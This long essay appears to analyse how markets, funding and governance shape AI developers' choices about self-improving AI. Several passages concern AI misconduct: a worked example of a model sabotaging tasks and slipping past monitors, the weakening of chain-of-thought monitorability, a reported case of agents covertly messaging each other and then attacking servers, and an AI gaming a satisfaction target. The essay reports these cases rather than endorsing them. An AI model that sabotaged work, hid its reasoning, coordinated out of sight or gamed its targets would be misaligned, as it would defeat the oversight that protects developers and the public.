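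Some analysts tried to value these arrangements. Before the S-1 came out, PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private investment, gave Anthropic's "governance optionality" a score of 8.0. It estimated that the filing could lower the score to as little as 5.5 or raise it to as much as 8.5. PitchBook did not yet know, among other things, whether the founders would have control or whether the trust that elects most of the board would keep its status.

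Jialiang Chang, a security engineer quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic highlights danger of AI recursive self-improvement*, suggests another approach, in which investors model a pause and a forced stop as separate scenarios. Suppose a company is worth 100 if nothing interrupts it, 90 if it pauses for a year and 20 if a government or an accident forces it to stop. With a 20% chance of a pause and a 5% chance of a forced stop, it is worth 94. The forced stop accounts for 4 of the 6 lost, although it is only a quarter as likely as a pause. A voluntary pause that removed all risk of a forced stop would raise the company's value only if that risk were above 12.5%. Managers who believe the risk is that high can defend a pause to shareholders on purely financial grounds.

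### The share price on November 30

The announcement of a six-week training delay looks like a test of how investors value waiting. Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on November 30, 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That implies a previous close of about $91.50 and a gain of roughly $130 billion in the company's market value.

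The price had been moving this much without any news of restraint, so this move is weak evidence that investors like it. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, when American indexes were at seven-month lows. The following week they fell below $83, a loss of at least 14%, and by the weekend before the announcement they had regained more than 10%. If the standard deviation of daily moves was about 5%, the price would rise or fall by 8% or more on roughly one day in nine.

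The direct effect of the delay would be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily moves in Anthropic's value. If a six-week delay pushed back all of the company's future profits by six weeks, and the yearly cost of delay were 10%, the company would lose 0.1 × 6/52, or about 1.2%, of its value. That is around $19 billion, but only a quarter of a typical day's move. With a yearly cost of delay of 50%, as in the earlier example with a strong rival, the loss would be nearly 6%, still close to a typical day's move.

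The announcement also combined several pieces of news. On the same day, Amodei adopted the 14-day waiting period, described a pause in general releases and called for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals too. An investor might have liked the prospect of regulation but disliked the delay, or might have inferred that a company worried about self-improvement must be close to achieving it. In the valuation example, news that managers will follow a good test raises the price from 240 to 280, and news that they are overcautious lowers it from 280 to 190. A rise could therefore mean nothing, or it could reflect better judgement or a larger prize.

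The share price move on November 30 is very weak evidence of whether investors reward or punish waiting. The $98.85 figure was an early price, not the close. A proper test would also compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies over the same hours and repeat the comparison for many announcements.

### Companies with little else to sell

Anthropic has a large business to fall back on if it waits, but some companies have raised money almost entirely on the prospect of self-improvement or superintelligence. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Recursive, a start-up trying to automate the work of AI researchers, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The venture capital firms GV and Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part, either directly or through an investment arm.

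Investors need little confidence in success to justify a valuation of that size. If success would make Recursive worth $500 billion, a chance of just under 1% is enough, before allowing for time and later share sales. Its investors can lose only what they put in. In the terms of the example, Recursive has a small probability p of success, a very large value S if it succeeds, and a value N close to zero if it never starts. A perfect test adds (1 − p) × N, which is almost nothing for a company with no other business, and waiting means giving up the chance of success that investors bought.

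Richard Socher, the chief executive of Recursive, argues that the profit motive provides a check, because a company that has spent billions on a misaligned AI will turn it off. His example is an AI that was told to raise customer satisfaction and gave out a $1,000 gift certificate on every call. A company would notice that because it would lose money on every call. The argument is much weaker for an AI that earns money while harming someone else, or one that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Lichtenberg replies that Socher assumes the AI can be turned off.

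The founders of Safe Superintelligence promised restraint from the beginning. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The founders said this would leave their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that investors had valued the company at $32 billion, although it had no product.

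That is good evidence that some investors will fund a company that intends to wait for safety, but weaker evidence that they would tolerate a long wait. A company without products has no quarterly sales to protect, but it also has no revenue to pay for computing power, so it depends completely on investors' patience. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change, both because timelines could be long and because he saw value in people experiencing powerful AI. Such a change would also give the company something to sell while it waits.

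### Microsoft's rights and the arrival of AGI

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft is an example of a large investor depending on someone else's judgement about a threshold. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology. The licence did not cover AGI, which OpenAI defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached AGI.

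The clause was meant to keep the most powerful technology out of purely commercial control. It also let OpenAI cut off its largest partner by making a declaration. Suppose Microsoft expected its rights to bring in 10 a year for ten years. A declaration after four years would cost it 60, even if the technology had barely changed that week. Reasonable people could also disagree about when the definition applied, because it left unclear how much of the economy's work counts as "most" and whether the system must do that work cheaply.

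In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also privately agreed on a financial standard. Under it, OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This standard is easier to check, but it has little to do with what the AI can do. A very capable system might never earn that much in a crowded market, while a much less capable one could if it had a monopoly.

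OpenAI always had less freedom to declare AGI in practice than on paper, because it needed Microsoft's money and data centres. OpenAI could still gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft could gain by disputing a true declaration, so neither company would have been a reliable source on whether the world had reached a dangerous stage.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first, and its share of OpenAI's revenue also depended on the panel's decision. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again so that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue until 2030 regardless of its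 technological progress, up to a total cap.

Each change made the power to decide when to declare AGI less valuable. The valuation example roughly predicts this, because an option held by one party is a liability to the other, which gave Microsoft a strong reason to bargain it away. The later arrangement is probably safer as well as more predictable, because people can now debate whether an AI system counts as AGI with much less money at stake.

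### What interest rates reveal

Share prices reflect bets on particular companies. A few economists have looked instead at bonds, whose prices depend on what investors expect for the whole economy. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make the case for this approach in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Someone who expects to be much richer soon has less reason to save, and so does someone who expects to be dead. In both cases a borrower has to offer more to get their money. In its simplest form, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

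interest rate = ρ + γg + m,

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its benefit, as in Jones's model, and m is the yearly chance of extinction.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If investors expected growth of 10% a year, it would rise to 11%. If they instead expected a 3% yearly chance of extinction, it would rise to 6%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish confirm with data from many countries that higher growth forecasts are associated with higher long-term real rates. These rates were low when they first presented the argument in early 2023, so they concluded that investors did not think transformative AI was highly likely in the next few decades.

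Interest rates may be a better guide than share prices to what investors expect, because fast growth pushes share prices in both directions. It raises future profits, but it also raises the rate at which investors discount them. Nobody can tell in advance, also, which companies will earn the profits or whether governments will let them keep the money.

The argument infers beliefs from prices, but few investors may have thought about the question at all. An investor who expects an intelligence explosion in 15 years also can't easily profit from everyone else's mistake, because the bet may take most of that time to pay off. And if most gains from AI went to a small group, the people who set bond prices might expect little growth in their own consumption. Although the low rates of 2023 are decent evidence of what investors believed, they are poor evidence of what AI would do, since much of the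 progress since then would have surprised those investors.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how American bond yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, they fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. This happened with ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds.

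In a standard model of consumption and asset prices, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought an extreme outcome, good or bad, had become less likely. A release could have this effect if it was less impressive than investors had expected. But over several weeks, a central bank's decision or an inflation report can easily affect bond markets more than a model release does, and there were few releases to average over. Still, the finding counts against the view that every new model brings investors closer to pricing in an explosion.

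Both studies predate the acceleration of 2026, so neither shows how investors interpreted it. If investors did come to expect an explosion, interest rates would rise, which would give developers a reason to start sooner. In the earlier example, raising the cost of delay from 0.10 to 0.18 shortens the best wait for a company with no rivals from nine and a half months to about three.

### Are the warnings sales talk?

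Anyone who sells shares in an AI company benefits if buyers believe that AI will soon build itself. This makes warnings that it will do so suspicious, especially those that Anthropic published in June, days after filing to go public. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February the company had dropped a pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it wants rules that would hold back its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation.

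Leo Fan, the founder of a computing start-up, makes a subtler version of the charge in the Miami Herald's article. He argues that if only a few laboratories could carry out a pause, it would protect their position. Socher agrees that slowing everyone equally would keep the leader in front. He also has an interest in this argument, since he heads a company that is trying to catch up, but he is right on this point, because an equal slowdown would preserve the current order and Anthropic wants to stay first.

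The same article proposed a poor test in June, treating the warning as real if the language about slowing down stayed in through legal review and appeared in the S-1's risk factors. Risk factors protect a company against later lawsuits, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. By Axios's count, Anthropic's risk factors section has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600. IT之家 also notes the sceptics' point that an S-1 is partly a sales document. So a frightening risk factor could be there to excite buyers, avoid liability or tell the truth, and could easily do all three.

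Two other kinds of evidence are more useful. The first is how Anthropic has described its progress when it could have exaggerated. In August, as its share sale approached, Anthropic publicly estimated a smaller acceleration from AI than METR thought the company's private figures supported. Concern about competitors may explain this caution, but a company that inflated every sign of self-improvement to attract investors would have published the higher figure.

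The other is what the company has given up. It has moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the running of its models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are now moving, according to Parekh. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, which delays revenue and gives rivals time to win its customers. Amodei calls the measures experiments, and the company could end them next month. Nobody outside the company can put a figure on what they cost, but they cost far more than publishing a blog post.

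Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has probably cost it more. After the company refused to agree that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Trump said in February that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. In the S-1, Anthropic warns that other customers may delay purchases or stay away. The dispute shows that its managers will lose business over a principle, but not that they would do so over the speed of research, where more money is at stake and a rival would gain directly.

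These costs make pure hype an unlikely explanation, at least for Anthropic. Everything the company has done is compatible with the milder charge that it believes its warnings and also knows they are good for business. Saying that AI will soon build itself should raise the payoff investors expect, while saying that the company may decline to let it should lower their estimate of the company's chance of earning that payoff. Anthropic made its June offer to pause conditional on similar action by rivals in several countries, so the offer did little to reduce that chance. The November measures have no such condition, which makes them better evidence, though they are much smaller than a pause.

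### How future funding presses a company to start

A company's finances may determine its choice even if its managers are sincere. Suppose the company in the valuation example has promised to pay 100 for computing power whatever happens. If it stays out, it is worth 100 before the payment, so its shareholders get nothing. If it starts, they have a 60% chance of getting 300. A perfect test adds nothing for them, because in the bad cases they get nothing whether or not the company starts. With a fixed payment of 50, the test still adds 20, half of what it adds without any payment. The suppliers would much prefer the company to heed a warning, since they would then receive their 100, but they usually have no vote.

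As of early November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the payments extend over roughly two decades. Some are due regardless of demand, and Mills reports that a missed payment could trigger defaults on other agreements and cut off the company's access to computing power, while its customers can cut their spending quickly. Unlike ordinary debt, these commitments buy computers, which Anthropic could redirect to customers or safety research. But if a slowdown reduced what customers would pay, the bills would stay the same.

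A developer can keep more freedom by renting computers for short periods, but this costs significantly more than renting under long contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which was a main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic has admitted to underestimating its needs in the past, so it probably rented this way to get computing quickly rather than to keep its freedom. But for a company that wanted to be able to slow down, the extra cost would be part of what it paid for that ability.

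For now, Anthropic can afford to wait. Mowshowitz estimates that it had about $131 billion on hand in October, and the offering raised $81 billion. Its total costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, so the money would cover nearly three years at that rate even with no revenue. The Reuters report attributes the gap between Anthropic's own 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone partly to investor pressure. Given how much cash Anthropic has, its fear of losing its lead explains the gap at least as well.

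Funding pressure is stronger for a company that has to raise money from investors every year or two. A constant yearly risk of losing its funding makes waiting less attractive, just as a rival does. In the earlier example, a 14% yearly risk is enough to make the company start at once. Few start-ups could count on keeping the risk below that level after a year of not building their product.

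## How does the prospect shape which research is pursued?

A company that must raise money soon needs something to show investors, so funding affects what it researches as well as when it starts. Its managers choose whether to automate AI research or build products, whether to release their best models or keep them for internal use, and whether to improve software or chips. They also choose between faster methods and methods that people can oversee more easily. These choices can matter as much as the start date, because some paths are much harder to stop.

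### Automating research or building products

Automating research may speed up everything a company does later, while products bring in money now. Suppose a company has one research team, and measure value in years of that team's product work at today's productivity. In the first year, a share x of the team works on automation and the rest builds products. After that the whole team builds products, and automation has raised its productivity by b√x. The square root reflects diminishing returns, since the first few people find the easiest gains. If the company can count on N more years of funding, its total is

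(1 − x) + N(1 + b√x).

Moving slightly more of the team to automation costs 1 per unit of x in the first year and brings in Nb ÷ (2√x) later. The best split makes the two equal:

x = (Nb ÷ 2)²,

or the whole team if this comes to more than 1.

| Years of funding after the first | b = 25% | b = 50% | b = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 25% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 14% | 56% | 100% |
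| 4 | 25% | 100% | 100% |

If the expected return b is 50% and the company has two more years of funding, it should put a quarter of the team on automation. Its total output is then 0.75 + 2 × 1.25 = 3.25, compared with 3 if all or none of the team works on automation. Doubling either the expected return or the years of funding left quadruples the best share, up to a maximum of 100%. If the company also has a 30% chance of losing its funding before each of those two years, it can expect only 1.19 years of benefit (0.7 + 0.49), and the best share drops from 25% to 9%.

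The split is very sensitive to b, which is mostly a matter of belief. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, predicted that the "effective workforce" of each leading American laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI took over the work. Anyone who believes that would use a b far above 100% and put everyone on automation. Someone who expects a shared supply of chips to limit what those AI workers can do would use a much lower b.

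A company can often automate its research and earn revenue from the same work, because a good programming agent is both a research tool and a product. If half of the automation work also sells, the company loses half as much revenue by doing it, and the best share of the team to assign to it rises fourfold. A company with one more year of funding and a b of 50% would then put 25% of its team on automation instead of 6%. This probably explains better than any grand plan why so many developers concentrated on coding. Even impatient investors have little reason to object, because customers pay for the tools that speed up work on the next model.

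### What the companies have chosen

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals for automating the company's research, with an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals, but that publishing them was in the public interest. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the interns as systems that can "meaningfully accelerate our researchers", according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. OpenAI also announced that one of its coding models, GPT-5.3-Codex, had helped build itself.

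These targets are useful to outsiders, who otherwise have to guess what the company is aiming for. But "intern" is a loose standard, and by some definitions the Claude agents that ran Anthropic's supervision project had already met it, although people had set the problem. The 2028 goal is more demanding. A public date also puts pressure on staff to meet it, and helps the company recruit employees and attract investors who want to take part in reaching the goal.

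Severin Field, who interviewed AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that making AI better at programming and AI research is increasingly a top priority at the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The newsletter *monday ai radar 23* contrasts their leaders, though: Altman and Dario Amodei focus on coding and self-improvement, while Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, seems more interested in scientific discovery. It offers a guess that this is one reason Google DeepMind has fallen behind. A company that fears the guess may be right has a reason to copy its rivals' choice of research.

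Some researchers have left large companies to work on automation alone. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several colleagues were leaving in August 2026 to launch Discovery Loop, which aims to accelerate and eventually automate machine-learning research. Recursive, the start-up that investors valued at $4.65 billion, has much the same aim. Neither has an established business to protect, so they hardly face the split between existing business and automation research that larger companies do.

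Outsiders see little of how the large companies divide their research effort. In a TIME article, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) presented an October 2026 report as a rare look at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. Doing both can be consistent, since a company can think a technology is dangerous and still prefer to build it first. A company's warnings are therefore poor evidence of how it assigns its researchers.

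### Keeping the best models inside

A developer with a model that is good at AI research can sell access to it, use it to build the next model, or both. The most detailed evidence on what researchers expect comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

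Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models for internal use and four expected public release. The other six expected something in between or thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

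The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would also help rivals. Another reason, given in 10 interviews, was that computing power is scarce, and chips that serve customers can't run research at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do $1 million worth of an AI researcher's work.

Suppose a company's chips could do $1 million worth of research labour, and customers would pay $250,000 to use the same chips. By this comparison, internal research is worth four times as much. But the comparison is a bit misleading, because the company can use only the customers' $250,000 to pay this year's bills. The millionth dollar of research labour may also be worth much less than the first if the AI researchers are waiting for experiments to finish. A company should therefore use its chips for the most valuable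 research first and sell access to the rest.

The main argument for public release was money, which participants raised in ten interviews. A start-up founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show growing revenue to do so. Others saw large gains from trade, because AI companies know little about most fields in which customers could use their models. Participants in seven interviews mentioned governments, which might demand access or, as one participant imagined, send the FBI. A few participants doubted that secrecy could last, since employees change jobs, spies steal information and other laboratories make the same discoveries.

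A company can also train its best model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a cheaper one for customers. This brings in revenue while making the best model harder to copy. It also hides how far ahead the private model is, and several participants worried that progress could accelerate without anyone outside the company seeing it.

The study is more useful for the reasons participants gave than as a measure of opinion. Only 14% of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field alone grouped the interviews into themes, and Claude sorted the answers that appear in the charts. The 20 participants who ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks may have agreed to talk because they already held that view. The interviews also predate the acceleration of 2026.

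Anthropic's conduct since then fits neither prediction neatly. The company released two new models on November 9, 2026. Three weeks later, it announced its pause in general releases, CNN reported (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause prevents outsiders from misusing a new model, but it doesn't stop the company from using that model to build a better one. Taken alone, it would even help the company's position, because rivals could not study or copy the new model.

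Anthropic's limits on internal use are therefore the more relevant evidence. Besides adopting the 14-day waiting period, the company restricted full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). This slows its research somewhat without making it more secret.

### Software, chips or the whole chain of production

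AI can improve the hardware it runs on as well as its own software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three cases. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves only algorithms, data and training methods. In an AI-technology explosion, it also improves chip design and manufacturing techniques. In a full-stack explosion, it also expands production, with more chip factories, power stations and machines to build them.

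| Type of explosion | Time for an improvement to take effect | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to months | The developer and its government |
| AI-technology | Months to years | Also chip designers, chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Full-stack | Years at first | Also energy and construction firms, and governments in many countries |

Software explosions could start fastest because nobody has to build anything. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites Davidson's March 2025 estimate that the software loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and possibly ten years. The other two types would start more gradually but could also become very fast. Davidson and his co-authors think the loops could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching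 physical limits. This extrapolates far beyond any experience, so the figure is mainly useful for showing that hardware limits may be a long way off.

The wider explosions remain possible even if software progress alone would slow down. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort yields 0.7 doublings of software quality and 0.5 doublings of chip quality. Software progress alone slows because its returns parameter, 0.7, is below 1. But the amount of AI labour depends on software quality multiplied by chip quality, so the exponents add, and each doubling of effort yields 1.2 doublings of AI labour. Each doubling then takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before (2^(1/1.2 − 1)). This assumes that research effort grows equally fast in both fields and that new chips replace old ones immediately, although in practice replacement would take time.

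A developer's incentives nevertheless favour software research. The developer already employs the people who do it, does not have to share the gains with a chipmaker, and gets those gains sooner. If a new chip takes two years to reach data centres, a company with three more years of funding has only one year to benefit from it. With b at 50%, the best share of the research team is 56% for software and 6% for chips.

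Fewer outsiders can interrupt the software route than any other, which is unfortunate for anyone who wants a say in how fast AI develops. The software route's gains would also go by default to one company or country, whereas a full-stack explosion would spread them across many.

Involving more parties makes it easier to stop the work only if the developer needs all of them. Suppose five suppliers each independently have a 20% chance of refusing to cooperate. If each makes a part that nobody else can make, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one refuses and halts the work. If any one of them could do the whole job, all five would have to refuse, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening. The chip industry of 2026 is closer to the first case, since a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A full-stack explosion could move it towards the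 second case as more countries built complete industries of their own.

### The argument for starting early

An older argument about timing also centered on hardware. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman called the combination of "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest. He reasoned that if powerful AI arrived while chips were scarce, it would have less spare computing power to expand into. Progress would be slower when it mattered most, and researchers would have more time to learn from real systems. He also thought that coordination would be easier if AGI came soon.

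Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. If an AI that can do research were built three years later, there would be eight times as many chips, so it could run eight times as many copies of itself on its first day. By this reasoning, a developer that delayed building such an AI would make the eventual jump in AI capabilities more sudden.

The argument leaves out the effect AI developers have on how fast the supply of chips grows. An early success attracts investors and rivals, who order more chips. If those orders shorten the doubling time of the chip stock from a year to nine months, the stock grows 16-fold in three years instead of eightfold. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman himself was seeking to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production, which is hard to reconcile with wanting chips to remain scarce.

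Starting early also created the rivalry that now makes waiting difficult. Altman assumed there would be few competitors when he argued that coordination would be easier, but the success of ChatGPT attracted more of them, with far more money. He was right that a year of studying real models teaches more than a year of speculation, and Amodei now makes a similar point in favour of slowing down. But Altman's argument is no longer much of a reason to hurry, because developers already use nearly all the chips they can get, which leaves little spare computing power for a faster start to use up. It is now mainly a warning about chips piling up during a pause.

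### Faster methods or methods people can check

The choice of research method affects oversight even if the developer has settled everything else. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's "monitorability" as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One of the best sources of evidence is the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. A person or another AI can read this text for signs of planned misbehavior.

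The most efficient way for a model to reason may not be in readable text. With "recurrent depth", for example, a model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't simply read. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model but would leave less of its reasoning visible. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) identified the reported technique as recurrent depth.

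An example shows why a developer might accept that trade. Suppose a readable AI researcher completes 1,000 tasks a month and tries to sabotage 1% of them. If a monitor catches 90% of the attempts, one a month gets through. A less readable model completes 1,300 tasks and attempts sabotage at the same rate, but the monitor catches only 60% of its attempts, so 5.2 get through. The developer gains 300 tasks and suffers 4.2 more successful sabotages, so it comes out ahead unless each sabotage sets it back by more than about 71 tasks' worth of work.

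In ordinary software, one bad error might reasonably count as much as the loss of 71 tasks. In recursive self-improvement, one successful sabotage could affect the next model and every model built with it, so the harm might be vastly greater. The developer is unlikely to account for that harm fully, because it sees the extra 300 tasks immediately but doesn't see the sabotage it missed. Losing those 300 tasks would also matter more to a company with a rival close behind.

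Better behaviour could make up for weaker monitoring. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If the faster model attempted sabotage in only 0.25% of its tasks, about 1.3 attempts a month would get through, nearly as few as with the readable model. But a developer needs good monitoring to find out whether the rate is 0.25% or 1%, because a model that is safer would look the same as one that only seems safer because its monitors see less.

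*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Pachocki co-wrote with a large group of AI researchers, warned that readable reasoning may be fragile and recommended that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out his co-authorship when safety researchers complained that Astra reasoned less in visible text. Pachocki replied that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, according to Kahn. He is evidently aware of the danger, so the episode is better evidence of a strong incentive than of carelessness.

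The problem is wider than one model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that greater capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Developers have one selfish reason to agree, since engineers find faults more easily in a model whose reasoning they can read. But that incentive protects readability only until a much faster method comes along.

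### Moving researchers to safety work

Anthropic's staff transfers are the clearest public case of a frontier developer changing its mix of research. The more than 100 technical staff now leaving capabilities teams are moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards against misuse, according to Rojas. The dozens who moved earlier did so indefinitely.

A transfer like this can help safety research more than it hurts capabilities research, because safety teams are usually smaller. Suppose 150 people move from a capabilities staff of 1,000 to a safety staff of 300, and that output in each field grows with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's calculation. Capabilities research then slows by 8% (√0.85 ≈ 0.92), while safety research speeds up by 22% (√1.5 ≈ 1.22). The staff numbers are invented, but the percentage gain exceeds the percentage loss whenever the receiving team is smaller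 and the people are about equally useful in both fields.

Capabilities researchers may not be ready to do safety research. Someone who has spent years making pretraining efficient has to learn a new field first, but the people who run reinforcement learning know better than most how a model learns to cheat for a reward. If each researcher directs a large group of AI agents, a developer that wants more safety research also has to move the agents and their computing power, so the number of people who move understates the change.

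The transfer does not stop capabilities research. Amodei expects smaller-scale work to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the six-week pretraining delay, a smaller share than the AI Futures Project's simulation suggests. He might be closer to the truth, partly because the transfer moves senior capabilities researchers to other work. Managers can move them back within days if a rival pulls ahead, whereas they could not repurpose a half-built chip factory that quickly.

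## Who inside a company makes the decision?

In December 2025 Jared Kaplan told the Guardian that people would have to decide, probably between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He thought this might be the biggest decision of all, because nobody can know where the process leads once an AI as capable as its makers is building a better one. He also worried that someone could use such a system to seize power. Kaplan described the decision as humanity's, but a few people at a company would probably make it first. He is one of those people, having co-founded Anthropic and, in October 2024, become its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who applies its safety framework.

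### Researchers and chief executives

A company's board never considers most of the small steps towards full recursive self-improvement. Research leads decide on many of them, and an engineer can decide whether odd behaviour is a reason to stop a run.

The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 show how much can depend on such people. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reconstructed the sequence from the company's disclosures. In May, a team noticed that agents working in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Around 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face,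 a platform for sharing AI models. As far as the public record shows, several people at OpenAI decided to continue a test, but nobody decided to run a dangerous system.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Someone would then have to decide whether to continue, whereas staff now continue by default. OpenAI is still working out the details.

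Larger decisions go to the chief executive. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement together and then informed the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that such decisions go to Anthropic's board. So at both companies the board probably influences timing mainly through its choice of chief executive.

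### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove four directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but a single "Class F" share carries 50.1% of the vote on those seats and on most other shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds this share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Holders of ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic issues.

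Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven founders' control ends once the number remaining in their joint company has been below three for 90 days. Four founders could therefore leave without ending it. The public can decide a vote only when the founders are deadlocked. If most founders cannot agree how to vote, the special share's votes divide in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, so a proposal that 70% of ordinary votes support would pass with 70% overall.

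*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before choosing a successor, they must notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That distinction matters more for judging whether a particular model should do research than for picking competent directors.

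The trust's power over any one research decision is indirect. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust does receive advance notice of certain actions, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A model that builds its successor inside Anthropic has not been transferred, so the trustees might have to learn about that work some other way.

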